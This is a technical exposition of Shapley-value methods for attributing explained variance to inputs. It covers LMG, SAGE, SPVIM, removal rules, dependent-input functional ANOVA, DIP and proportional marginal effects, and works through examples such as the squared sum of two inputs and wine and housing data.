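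Enlarging the class of predictors never lowers the variance explained by any subset of inputs, but it can lower the share of X₁. That share is the average of what X₁ explains alone and what it adds after X₂. If X₂ explains more in the larger class while X₁ alone and the pair explain the same as before, X₁ adds less after X₂ and its share falls. Both allocations are correct, each for the class of predictors it assumes. A laboratory that can fit only straight lines gains nothing by measuring X₂, while one that can fit a parabola can measure X₂ instead of X₁ and lose nothing.

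The analyst has to decide which predictors to use to explain the variance. Researchers have used three kinds: a type of model refitted to every subset of inputs, a single fitted model with some of its inputs withheld, and the best prediction that the data allow.

### Refitting a model class on each subset

The oldest approach comes from linear regression, where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed adding the regressors one at a time, refitting the regression at each step, and averaging each regressor's gain in R² over all orders. The result is called LMG, after their initials. As Owen and Prieur point out, LMG is the Shapley value when a subset's worth is its R², so in the notation above it uses v_G with linear G.

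Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026) trace the method's history in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*. It attracted little notice at first, probably because even ten regressors require 1,024 regressions. Others then rediscovered it under names such as "averaging over orderings" and "hierarchical partitioning". Stufken identified it as the Shapley value in 1992, and Lipovetsky and Conklin used the Shapley framework explicitly in 2001.

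In a small example, Bell and colleagues draw 50 training and 50 test observations of three correlated features, with true weights of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.1, and measure R² on the test data.

| Features used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test R² | 0.81 | 0.69 | −0.43 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

Feature 2 adds 0.69 when it comes first but only 0.11 after feature 1, because the two overlap. Averaging over the six orders gives features 1, 2 and 3 shares of 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14. The negative share comes from sampling error. The line fitted to 50 observations of feature 3 did worse on the test data than predicting the mean. In the whole population, with the same weights and correlations, the best straight line through feature 3 would explain about 19 percent of the variance, and v_G is never negative.

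The case for refitting is strongest when the analyst has good reason to use a particular kind of model. Suppose a health agency will publish a linear risk score and wants to know which questions to keep on its form. If it drops a question, it will refit the score, and the remaining coefficients will recover some of the lost information. The agency therefore loses only the difference in R² between the score fitted with the question and the score refitted without it. It doesn't matter to the agency that a neural network could predict risk better from the same answers.

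The method also extends beyond linear regression, but the measure of fit must be chosen carefully. Acemoglu and colleagues want a measure that is 0 without regressors, never falls when a regressor is added and never exceeds 1. The log-likelihood, a common choice, is not 0 without regressors, so the shares add up to the full model's improvement over the model without regressors, not to the full model's log-likelihood. They recommend an R² based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This R² equals the ordinary R² for linear regression and also works for yes-or-no outcomes and counts, but for those outcomes the shares are not shares of variance.

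For (X₁ + X₂)², LMG with two linear regressors gives each input a share of 0 and an overall R² of 0, which is correct for linear regression. An analyst who suspects curvature would add columns for X₁², X₂² and X₁X₂, and must then decide whether the players are the columns or the inputs. If each column is a player, the squares get ¼ each and the interaction gets its own share of ½. If the players are the two inputs, and the product column enters once both are present, each input gets ½. Regression software usually treats every column as a player, so an analyst who enters the product as a column will report the interaction separately, perhaps unintentionally.

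### Withholding inputs from one fixed model

Refitting can't tell a bank how its own credit model works, because every refit produces a different model. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, therefore keep one trained model f and measure how its accuracy falls when they withhold some of its inputs. Their method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), uses the value function

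v_f(S) = E[loss of the mean prediction] − E[loss of f when it has only X_S],

where the loss compares predictions with the true outcomes. If the loss is squared error and the outcome is the model's own output, SAGE values are the Shapley effects.

A trained model normally needs all of its inputs, so one must first decide what it should predict from X_S alone. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define three rules:

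- *Baseline removal* sets the missing inputs to fixed values b, so the prediction is f(x_S, b).
- *Marginal removal* draws the missing inputs from their joint distribution, ignoring the known values, and averages f over the draws.
- *Conditional removal* draws them from their distribution given the known values. The average is the conditional mean E[f | X_S = x_S].

Marginal and conditional removal agree when the inputs are independent. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that baseline removal with b at the mean agrees with both if the function is also linear in each input separately. The product X₁X₂ satisfies this condition, but (X₁ + X₂)² doesn't, because it contains squared terms. Setting x₂ to its mean of 0 gives a prediction of x₁², while averaging over X₂ gives x₁² + 1.

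The choice of baseline matters a great deal for the interaction. Set the missing inputs of (X₁ + X₂)² to the same value b. The model then predicts (x₁ + b)² from X₁ alone, and the variance of this prediction is 2 + 4b². The same is true of X₂. If a subset's worth is the variance of its prediction, which Fumagalli and colleagues call the sensitivity game, the interaction entry is

8 − 2(2 + 4b²) = 4 − 8b²,

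out of an output variance of 8. It is 4 for b = 0, zero for b = 1/√2 and −4 for b = 1.

A negative entry can't be a variance. Under baseline removal, the interaction function is 2(x₁ − b)(x₂ − b), which has variance 4 + 8b². Unless b is 0, this function contains the terms −2bx₁ and −2bx₂, which are negatively correlated with the main effects. The negative covariance lowers the entry by 16b², to 4 − 8b².

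SAGE's squared-error loss gives another set of numbers. Without any inputs, the model predicts 4b², which generally differs from the mean output of 2, so part of the improvement from adding inputs comes from correcting this bias. The total improvement is 12 − 16b² + 16b⁴. Each input alone contributes 5 − 18b² + 15b⁴, and the interaction contributes the remaining 2 + 20b² − 14b⁴.

| Removal rule | Variance of predictions: each input alone | Interaction | Total | Reduction in squared error: each input alone | Interaction | Total |
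|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline b = 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Baseline b = 1/√2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | −0.25 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Baseline b = 1 | 6 | −4 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Marginal or conditional | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The row for b = 1/√2 is the most striking. The model without inputs predicts the mean output, so the comparison looks fair, and both totals are 8. Yet the interaction is zero by one measure and larger than the total by the other. The prediction from X₁ alone varies a lot but is no closer to the output than the mean is. This can't happen with conditional removal, because the variance of the prediction then always equals the reduction in squared error.

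The Shapley shares show none of this. By symmetry, each input gets half of the total in every row. Even for the asymmetric model (2X₁ + X₂)², the sensitivity game with a common baseline gives 80 and 20 percent whatever the value of b, because the baseline adds the same amount, 16b², to what each input explains alone. Anyone who reports interactions computed with a baseline should therefore report the baseline too.

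Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal for three reasons. The conditional mean is the function of X_S closest to the full model in mean squared error. If the full model is the best possible predictor, the conditional mean is the best possible predictor that uses only X_S. Conditional removal also never evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that don't occur.

Defenders of marginal removal want an input that the model ignores to get no credit. Suppose f = X₁, and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. Conditional removal gives each input half the credit, since either one reveals the output. Marginal removal gives X₁ all the credit, because changing X₂ alone never changes the prediction. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) takes the view that the two rules measure different things. It prefers conditional removal for questions about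 information and considers marginal removal suited to questions about the effect of intervening on an input, but regards the matter as unsettled.

A model with an interaction can make marginal removal behave strangely. Kumar and colleagues consider a data set with two independent inputs and a third column X₃ = X₁X₂ that an analyst has added. One could then write the squared sum as

f = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₃.

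On real data, this model gives the same predictions as the previous one. But marginal removal redraws x₃ without regard to x₁ and x₂, so it evaluates the model at points that can't occur, such as x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, x₃ = −3. It therefore treats the model as an additive function of three columns, with shares of ¼, ¼ and ½ and no interaction. With conditional removal, X₁ and X₂ together still explain all the output variance, which is more than the sum of what each explains alone.

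SAGE adds a comparison with true outcomes to a sensitivity analysis. Suppose the outcome is (X₁ + X₂)² but a badly fitted model predicts 3X₁² − 1. The predictions have variance 18, all of it due to X₁, so a sensitivity analysis attributes all the importance to X₁. But the mean squared error is 14, worse than the 8 from always predicting the mean, so the SAGE value of X₁ is 8 − 14 = −6. An engineer would want both the variance and the SAGE value, since the first measures how much the predictions depend on X₁ and the second measures how much that dependence increases the error.

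Covert and colleagues use this property to find faults in data. In one experiment, they trained a model on records of a bank's marketing calls and then shifted the month by one in the test data. The month's SAGE value fell well below its value on correctly coded data, which pointed to the corrupted column.

### Importance in the data themselves

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, distinguish a variable's importance within a fitted algorithm from its importance in the population, which may matter more to a hospital deciding which measurements to collect. For population importance, Williamson and Feng define the worth of a subset of inputs as the best predictive performance that any function of those inputs could achieve, with a predictor class that is "essentially unrestricted up to regularity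 conditions". They call the resulting Shapley value the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM).

If performance means R² and the inputs determine the outcome, as in (X₁ + X₂)², SPVIM is the Shapley effect divided by the output variance, so each input gets ½. If the outcome also contains noise, the shares add up to less than 1, and the remainder is variance that no function of these inputs can explain. The main appeal of the unrestricted class is that this remainder depends on the inputs and not on the analyst's choice of model.

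The drawback of an unrestricted class of predictors is that nobody can fit it. Williamson and Feng sample subsets of inputs, train a flexible model on each and combine the results by least squares. They prove that this method gives valid confidence intervals if, among other conditions, the fitted models approach the best possible ones fast enough as the amount of data grows. When they applied it to deaths in intensive care, different machine-learning algorithms produced similar importance estimates. This agreement is reassuring, but the algorithms would also agree if they all missed the same interaction.

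Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, try to avoid prediction by defining the worth of a subset as a measure of statistical dependence between its inputs and the outcome. One such measure is the distance correlation, which is zero only if the inputs and the outcome are independent. This approach doesn't require a trained model, so an analyst can use it before choosing one.

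To show why R² is not enough, they take five independent inputs, uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome

Y = 2X₂² + 4X₃² + 6X₄² + 8X₅².

The outcome is a weighted sum of squared inputs. Each square has the same variance, so the shares of the outcome's variance are proportional to the squared coefficients, and X₄ explains 36/120, or 30 percent. A straight line through X₄ has an R² of only about 0.0043. The experiment is a good argument against linear predictors, but it has no bearing on interactions, because an additive model would explain all of the variance.

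In their next example, the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two fair bits is 1, a pure interaction like the product of two random signs. The distance-correlation measure is 0 for each bit alone and 0.53 for both together, so each bit gets a Shapley value of 0.265. An XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, classified perfectly, but its built-in importance score gave nearly all the credit to one bit.

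In the same example, the distance correlation shares add up to only 0.53, even though the two bits determine the outcome completely. Distance correlation reaches 1 only for linear relationships, so a total below 1 can reflect either noise or nonlinearity. It can also fall when an input is added to a subset, which makes negative shares possible. Explained variance with unrestricted predictors has neither problem here. It gives each bit half of the variance, so the shares add up to the whole. Dependence measures are better suited to detecting whether the inputs and the outcome are related than to dividing a known quantity among the inputs.

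Fryer and colleagues put them to good use in checking a model. They simulate

Y = X₁ + X₂ + 5X₃X₄X₅ + noise,

where X₁, X₂ and X₃ are standard Gaussian and X₄ and X₅ are fair bits that switch the effect of X₃ on or off. They fit a linear regression and compare how strongly each input is related to the outcomes and to the model's predictions. The predictions depend too much on X₃ and too little on X₄ and X₅. After they add the three-way product to the regression, the differences are no longer significant.

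This result follows from how much variance each class of predictors can explain. The product term has variance 6.25. A linear predictor replaces it with 1.25X₃, where 1.25 is its average slope in X₃. This linear term has a variance of only 1.56 and doesn't involve the switches, so the linear class gives them nothing. With unrestricted predictors, equal division gives X₃ about 3.65 of the 6.25 and each switch about 1.30, which is about 16 percent of the variance of Y.

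### Where practice mixes the answers

LMG, SAGE and SPVIM measure different things, although their results often coincide. Covert and colleagues show that, with squared error, SAGE gives a model equal to the true conditional mean the same value function as the unrestricted class. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) adds that training a separate model for each subset gives the same result as conditional removal if every model is optimal. These conditions are strict, and several common practices violate them.

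One approach is to treat linear regressions as estimates of the predictive power available when the class of predictors is unrestricted. Covert and colleagues list the Shapley method of Lipovetsky and Conklin, which fits a linear model to every subset of the inputs, among the methods that approximate this quantity. For (X₁ + X₂)², the linear approximation is 0 and the true value is 8.

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, write that SAGE with R² as its performance measure is equivalent to LMG. For a linear model this holds if the conditional mean of each missing input is a linear function of the known ones, as with Gaussian inputs. It fails in the earlier example with Y = X₁ = (X₂² − 1)/√2. There the model f = X₁ is linear and fits perfectly, but LMG gives 1 and 0, while SAGE with conditional removal gives ½ and ½.

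They also describe how refitting can fail unnoticed. Medical models often treat thousands of gene measurements linearly and a few clinical variables more flexibly. If a subset omits a flexible variable, the refitted model has to recover its effect through the genes, which it can use only linearly. In their simulation, refitting failed to pass a quadratic effect on to a correlated variable, while conditional removal did so correctly.

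Restricting a submodel to linear functions can reduce a variable's Shapley share to zero. Suppose the outcome is D², where D is a clinical variable, and G is a gene score that has a correlation of 0.8 with D, both standard Gaussian. The best prediction from G is 0.64G² + 0.36, which explains 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the variance. G adds nothing once D is known, so its Shapley share is half of that, about 20 percent. If the submodel is linear in G, the share is zero. Van de Wiel and colleagues call such values incorrect, which is true if the question is how much information the genes carry, but the values are correct for a hospital that will only ever use genes linearly.

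A learner's settings can restrict the class of predictors as effectively as a formula. A boosted tree model adds up the predictions of many small trees, and a tree that makes only one split uses only one input. If every tree makes only one split, the model is additive, however many trees it has. Trained on (X₁ + X₂)², such a model gives each input a share of about ¼, with no interaction. It can explain at most half of the variance, or 1/d for the square of a sum of d equally weighted inputs, however much data it is trained on.

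Trees with at most three successive splits can combine up to three inputs, which is enough to represent the square of any weighted sum but not a product of four centred inputs. Fryer and colleagues use this limit to model deaths in a US health survey with 16 inputs. The limit is sensible, and shallow trees often predict well, but refitting them on every subset of inputs measures v_G for a class without four-way interactions, rather than a property of the population.

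Analysts can't tell from the overall R² alone whether the unexplained variance is interaction or noise. An additive model of (X₁ + X₂)² leaves a variance of 4 unexplained, and so does a perfect model of X₁² + X₂² when the output also contains noise of variance 4. To distinguish the two cases, analysts can fit a richer class and see whether the test error falls. If it falls from 4 to nearly 0, the missing half was interaction. If it doesn't fall, the remainder may be noise or an interaction that the richer class also misses.

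The removal rule can also differ between a method's definition and its computation. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional means, but according to *shapr* (2025), a description of software for conditional Shapley values, the computation they suggested gives the marginal version. Similarly, Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal but use marginal draws in their experiments, and they state that this changes the cooperative game. With marginal draws, two identical inputs may get different scores, and a sensitive attribute such as race can score zero even if the model uses a close substitute such as a postcode. Gnasso notes that recent releases of the widely used TreeSHAP software also default to marginal removal.

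Gnasso calls the target of the 2026 paper a conditional SAGE importance, but it is the Shapley effect, because its loss compares the restricted prediction with the model's own output f(X) rather than the true outcome. The value of a subset is then −E[Var(f | X_S)], which differs from v(S) only by the constant Var(f), and constants cancel in the Shapley formula. For the badly fitted model 3X₁² − 1, this target would give X₁ a score of 18, whereas SAGE with true outcomes gives −6.

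## Correlated inputs: telling interaction from shared information

When two inputs are independent, any variance they explain together beyond the sum of what each explains alone comes from their interaction. When they are correlated, each carries information about the other, so adding up what they explain alone counts some of that information twice. The surplus v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) then mixes interaction with shared information, so it can be zero despite an interaction or positive without one.

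### Why the components stop adding up

Owen and Prieur show the problem with a function that has no interaction at all. Let X₁ and X₂ be standard Gaussians with correlation r, and let f = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂. Since X₁ predicts X₂ as rX₁, the best prediction of f from X₁ is (β₁ + rβ₂)X₁. The usual functional ANOVA recipe, which subtracts the smaller terms from each conditional mean, then gives

f₁ = (β₁ + rβ₂)X₁

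f₂ = (β₂ + rβ₁)X₂

f₁₂ = −rβ₂X₁ − rβ₁X₂.

The three terms still add up to f, but the "interaction" is a sum of one-input functions that only subtracts what the main effects counted twice. For X₁ + X₂ with r = 0.5, the terms have variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, although the output variance is 3. Calculating the interaction from explained variance doesn't help, because it gives a negative value, 3 − 2.25 − 2.25 = −1.5.

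Stone (1994) and Hooker (2007) repaired the recipe by requiring each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs. This condition, hierarchical orthogonality, gives the natural answer for the linear function: main effects β₁X₁ and β₂X₂, and no interaction. But the two main effects can still be correlated with each other, so

Var(f) = β₁² + β₂² + 2rβ₁β₂,

and the last term belongs to neither input. How to allocate such covariance terms is the main difficulty with dependent inputs, according to Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*. A simple solution is to give each input half. For 3X₁ + X₂ with r = −0.5, the output variance is 9 + 1 − 3 = 7, and this rule gives X₁ a share of 7.5 and X₂ a share of −0.5.

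Owen and Prieur object to the dependent-input ANOVA partly because of such negative scores, which put X₂ below an input that the function ignores. They also object that the decomposition often isn't available. The existence proof in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires the joint density to stay above a fixed fraction of the density the inputs would have if groups of them were independent. Even correlated Gaussians violate this condition. So do distributions with holes, such as a uniform distribution on the triangle where x₁ ≤ x₂, or a simpler one that puts all the probability on the points (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). In engineering, safety or cost limits produce regions like the triangle.

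Shapley effects avoid both problems. They require only the explained variance of each subset, which exists for any output with finite variance, and they are never negative. For 3X₁ + X₂ with r = −0.5, X₁ alone explains a variance of 6.25 and X₂ alone explains 0.25, so the Shapley effects are 6.5 and 0.5. Owen and Prieur also test an extreme case, f = 10⁶X₁ + X₂ with X₁ = 10⁶X₂. X₁ has the larger coefficient and the larger variance, but the Shapley effects are equal, which they consider reasonable because either input alone determines f.

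### What later decompositions changed

The availability objection is weaker than it was in 2017. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove that a unique hierarchically orthogonal decomposition exists under two milder conditions. No group of inputs may determine another, and the dependence between groups must not be too strong. For two inputs, both conditions hold if the maximal correlation is below 1. This is the highest correlation that any function of X₁ can have with any function of X₂. It is |r| for correlated Gaussians, ½ for the triangle, and ½ for the three points if they are equally likely, so all three cases have a decomposition. In the three-point case the interaction is always zero, since a constant and two one-input terms can fit any three output values. With more inputs, the second condition covers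 all pairs of groups at once and is harder to satisfy.

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate the terms. It constructs explicit building blocks for each one by dividing products of Legendre polynomials by the density of the inputs involved, so that finding the decomposition becomes a regression problem. But the proof requires the inputs to lie in a bounded box and have a density that never comes close to zero, which again excludes Gaussians.

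Contributions can still be negative, but Il Idrissi and colleagues split each one into a structural part, which is the term's own variance, and a correlative part, which is the sum of its covariances with the other terms. In 3X₁ + X₂ with r = −0.5, X₂ has a structural contribution of 1 and a correlative contribution of −1.5, which is more informative than a total of −0.5. *Functional data decomposition reveals unexpectedly strong soil moisture-precipitation coupling* (2025) applies a similar split to a simulated output with two equally important inputs. When the inputs are independent, each has a structural share of 43.8 percent and a negligible correlative share. When they are correlated, each has a structural share of 30.9 percent and a correlative share of 17.5 percent, and the interaction explains only 2 percent of the variance.

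An interaction shrinks in this way because correlation lets single inputs do some of its work. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, use the example X₁ + X₁X₂ with correlated standard Gaussians. If r = 0, X₂ has no main effect. Otherwise it has the main effect r(X₂² − 1)/(1 + r²), because knowing X₂ now says something about the product. The variance of the interaction is

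(1 − r²)²/(1 + r²),

which falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0.45 at r = 0.5 and 0.02 at r = 0.9. When the two inputs are nearly identical, X₁X₂ is nearly X₁², and a function of one input is enough.

### Separating interaction from dependence

A full decomposition has a term for every subset of inputs. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, need far fewer terms because they compare only two groups of inputs at a time, for example one input and all the others. They use their method, DIP (disentangling interactions and dependencies), to explain why the two groups together predict an outcome better or worse than the sum of their separate contributions.

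Let f be the best prediction of the outcome from all inputs, and let X₁ and X₂ stand for the two groups. The method first finds the sum g₁(X₁) + g₂(X₂) that comes closest to f in mean squared error. Each of the two functions may contain interactions within its own group. The pure interaction is the residual,

h = f − g₁ − g₂.

A least-squares residual is uncorrelated with everything the fit could have used, and here the fit could have used any function of X₁ and any function of X₂. So E[h | X₁] and E[h | X₂] are both zero, and a forecaster who knows only one group learns nothing about h. The output variance is therefore

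Var(f) = Var(g₁) + Var(g₂) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂) + Var(h).

The best prediction from the first group alone is g₁ + E[g₂ | X₁], which explains

v({1}) = Var(g₁) + Var(E[g₂ | X₁]) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂).

The formula for v({2}) is the same with the groups exchanged. Subtracting both from Var(f) gives the decomposition:

v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) = Var(h) − D,

D = Var(E[g₁ | X₂]) + Var(E[g₂ | X₁]) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂).

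The dependence term D is zero if the groups are independent. Its first two parts measure how well each group can predict the other's main effect. They are never negative, so they can only reduce the surplus. The covariance can have either sign, and if it is negative enough, the two groups can explain more together than separately even if they don't interact.

König and colleagues illustrate this with exam results. Students get 4 points for doing their homework and 2 for attending a review session. Half of the students do each, but those who do their homework tend to skip the session, so only a quarter of all students do either both or neither. Attendance alone explains no variance, because students who attend mostly lack the homework points, which exactly offsets the points they gain by attending. Homework alone explains a variance of 2.25, and the two together explain 3. The surplus of 0.75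 comes entirely from dependence, with D = 1.25 − 2 = −0.75.

Dependence can also hide an interaction. Take

Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂,

with standard Gaussian inputs. If c = 0 and the inputs are uncorrelated, each explains half of the variance alone and both explain all of it. If c = √6 and the correlation is 0.5, the output variance is 10.5 and each input alone explains 5.25, which is again exactly half. The explained variance of every subset is the same share as before. But now the pure interaction accounts for 26 percent of the variance, and the dependence term, which consists of 7 percent from cross-prediction and 19 percent from covariance, cancels it.

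Every index that uses only v, including Shapley effects, Sobol' indices and the various Shapley interaction indices for pairs, must therefore give the same normalised results for the two cases. Telling them apart also requires the fit of the best additive predictor. The correlation between the inputs cannot replace it. König and colleagues give three functions of Gaussian inputs, all with a correlation of 0.5, for which one input explains about 70 percent of the output variance, the other 30 percent and both together 100 percent, yet the functions have different pure interactions.

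Strongly correlated inputs can have a dependence term of zero. Suppose two two-digit numbers share their first digit, their last digits are independent, and the output is the sum of the last digits. The numbers are highly correlated, but neither gives any information about the other's contribution to the output.

### The squared sum with correlated inputs

For (X₁ + X₂)², the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The sum X₁ + X₂ has variance 2(1 + r), so the output variance is 8(1 + r)². Given X₁, the other input has mean rX₁ and variance 1 − r², and the best prediction is

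E[f | X₁] = (1 + r)²X₁² + 1 − r².

Its variance is 2(1 + r)⁴, so one input alone explains a share of (1 + r)²/4.

The two squares are already one-input functions, so only the cross term 2X₁X₂ needs an additive approximation. Apart from a constant, the best one is 2r(X₁² + X₂²)/(1 + r²). To check this, average the residual over X₂ while holding X₁ fixed. The cross term becomes 2rX₁², and the approximation becomes 2r(X₁² + r²X₁²)/(1 + r²), which is also 2rX₁². The two cancel, as they must for a pure interaction. The residual has variance 4(1 − r²)²/(1 + r²), and dividing by the output variance gives

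pure interaction share = (1 − r)² / (2(1 + r²)).

The dependence term's share is r²(1 + r)²/(2(1 + r²)).

| Correlation r | Output variance | Share explained by one input alone | Surplus of the pair | Pure interaction | Dependence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 | 16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.56 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
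| 0.9 | 28.9 | 0.90 | −0.81 | 0.003 | 0.81 |

At r = √2 − 1, each input alone explains exactly half of the output's variance, although 15 percent of that variance is pure interaction. Judged only by explained variance, the output would look like a sum of two independent contributions.

The interaction's variance is 1.8 at both r = −0.5 and r = 0.5, but its share of the output variance falls from 0.90 to 0.10 because the output variance rises from 2 to 18. Negatively correlated inputs tend to cancel in the sum, so the output varies little and the interaction makes up most of its variance.

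The Shapley effects show none of this, because by symmetry each input gets half of the variance at every correlation. In DIP terms, an input's Shapley share is what it explains alone, plus half of the pure interaction, minus half of the dependence term. This is 0.0625 + 0.45 − 0.0125 = 0.5 at r = −0.5, and 0.5625 + 0.05 − 0.1125 = 0.5 at r = 0.5. The share comes mostly from interaction at r = −0.5 and mostly from what the input explains alone at r = 0.5.

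How much an input explains alone also depends on how one averages over the other. At r = 0.5, marginal averaging ignores the correlation and predicts X₁² + 1, which has a variance of 2, or 0.11 of the output variance. Conditional averaging predicts 2.25X₁² + 0.75, which accounts for 0.56. Measured by the reduction in squared error, the conditional prediction still accounts for 0.56, while the marginal one accounts for 0.33 because it gets the direction of X₁'s effect right but underestimates its size.

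As a result, the interaction share at r = 0.5 has several possible values. Subtracting the single inputs' shares from the whole gives 0.78 with marginal averaging and −0.13 with conditional averaging, while DIP gives 0.10. Il Idrissi and colleagues define "pure interaction" differently, as the interaction share the model would have if its inputs were independent but kept their individual distributions. For the squared sum, this share is 0.50 at every correlation.

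The last two numbers answer different practical questions. DIP's 0.10 means that, in this population, an additive model can explain 90 percent of the variance. The best one is

1.8X₁² + 1.8X₂² − 0.6.

It predicts 13.8 both at X₁ = X₂ = 2, where the true output is 16, and at X₁ = 2 and X₂ = −2, where the true output is 0. Points like the second are rare when the correlation is 0.5, so they add little to the average error. An engineer who plans to set the two inputs separately will reach such points often and should use the share for independent inputs, 0.50.

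### Wine and house prices

König and colleagues applied DIP to two data sets. For each input, they refitted the model without it and measured the drop in explained variance. They then split this drop into what the input explains alone, its pure interaction with all other inputs, and the dependence term. They estimated these parts using a boosted additive model, with and without interactions between the input and the others, and measured them on test data.

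The first data set contains about 6,500 wines with ten chemical measurements and a quality score. Density and residual sugar had the largest losses. Sugar explains little alone but adds much to what other inputs explain. The reason is similar to that in the exam example. Sugar makes wine denser, the two have opposite effects on quality, and these effects largely cancel unless the model includes both. An analyst who treated every positive surplus as an interaction would misread this case. Citric acidity had almost no loss, although it was among the best single predictors, because volatile acidity and other measurements carry much of the same information.

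In the second data set, the task was to predict median house prices in about 20,000 Californian districts in 1990. Longitude and latitude had the largest losses, and here the cause was mostly interaction, since it takes both coordinates to identify a location. Proximity to the ocean and income each predicted prices well on their own but lost most of their importance when the other inputs were known. The interaction between longitude and latitude depends partly on the map's axes, just as the interaction in (X₁ + X₂)² disappears after a rotation. If prices fell steeply near a straight diagonal coastline and more slowly further inland, longitude and latitude would interact, but coordinates parallel and perpendicular to the coast would not.

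DIP doesn't divide the output variance among the inputs. If the analysis compares each input in turn with all the others, it counts an interaction between two inputs twice, once for each input. For the square of a sum of d independent, equally weighted inputs, each comparison gives a pure interaction share of 2(d − 1)/d². With ten inputs, each share is 0.18 and the total is 1.8, twice the actual interaction share of 0.9.

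### Dividing in proportion

When inputs are correlated, the equal division behind Shapley effects can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose the output is X₁, and X₂ is an unused input that has correlation r with X₁. X₂ explains a fraction r² of the output variance on its own and adds nothing after X₁, so its Shapley effect is the average of the two, r²/2. Researchers call this "Shapley's joke". *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative, the proportional marginal effects (PME), which give unused inputs no credit.

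PME differ from Shapley effects in two ways. They value a set of inputs by its total effect, the variance lost when the whole set is unknown and all other inputs are known. And they don't treat all orders of the inputs as equally likely. As each order adds inputs one at a time, it passes through a series of growing sets. PME make the probability of an order inversely proportional to the product of these sets' values, so orders that start with unimportant inputs get more weight. With two inputs, the result is simple. Each gets a share of the variance in proportion to its total effect:

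PME_i = T_i / (T₁ + T₂).

An unused input has a total effect of zero, however strongly it is correlated with the others, so its share is zero. Herin and colleagues prove that, with more inputs, PME give zero to exactly those inputs that aren't needed to compute the output, provided no input is a function of the others.

The rule also suits readers who judge fairness by ratios, because adding a second input changes both inputs' shares by the same factor, whereas under Shapley values it changes them by the same amount.

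The difference is largest for weak inputs with strong correlations. Cho and Joseph consider X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, where all inputs have variance 1, X₁ and X₃ have correlation 0.9, and X₂ is independent of both. X₃ contributes almost nothing to the sum, but its Shapley share is 0.2028, while its PME is 0.0000005. Removing unused inputs before computing Shapley effects would not solve this problem, because X₃ has a nonzero coefficient and even a perfect screening would keep it.

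In the squared sum with unequal weights, (2X₁ + X₂)², PME and Shapley effects respond differently to correlation.

| Correlation r | Pure interaction | Shapley shares | PME |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.781, 0.219 | 0.696, 0.304 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.727, 0.273 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.735, 0.265 | 0.769, 0.231 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.563, 0.437 | 0.794, 0.206 |

As r approaches 1, the Shapley shares approach one half each, because either input then nearly determines the output. The PME shares approach 0.8 and 0.2, which are the squared weights, 4 and 1, divided by their sum. PME are much better than Shapley values for recovering these weight shares from strongly correlated inputs.

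With independent inputs, however, PME are further from the weight shares than Shapley effects are, and they favour the weaker input. This is because PME are proportional to the total effects here. The total effects, 0.96 and 0.36, each include the whole interaction of 0.32, so they add up to 1.32. Scaling both by the same factor to make them sum to 1 takes 0.233 from X₁ and 0.087 from X₂. As a result, X₁ gets 27 percent of the interaction and X₂ gets 73 percent.

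The same happens with any two independent inputs. PME divide their interaction in inverse proportion to their total effects, so the input with the smaller total effect receives the larger part. If X₂ has a weight share of 1 percent, its Shapley share is 1 percent and its PME is almost 2 percent. Dividing in proportion to what each input explains alone would favour the stronger input, but unused inputs could then receive a share. If the model uses only X₁, and X₂ is correlated with X₁, this rule would give X₂ a share of r²/(1 + r²), even more than its Shapley effect.

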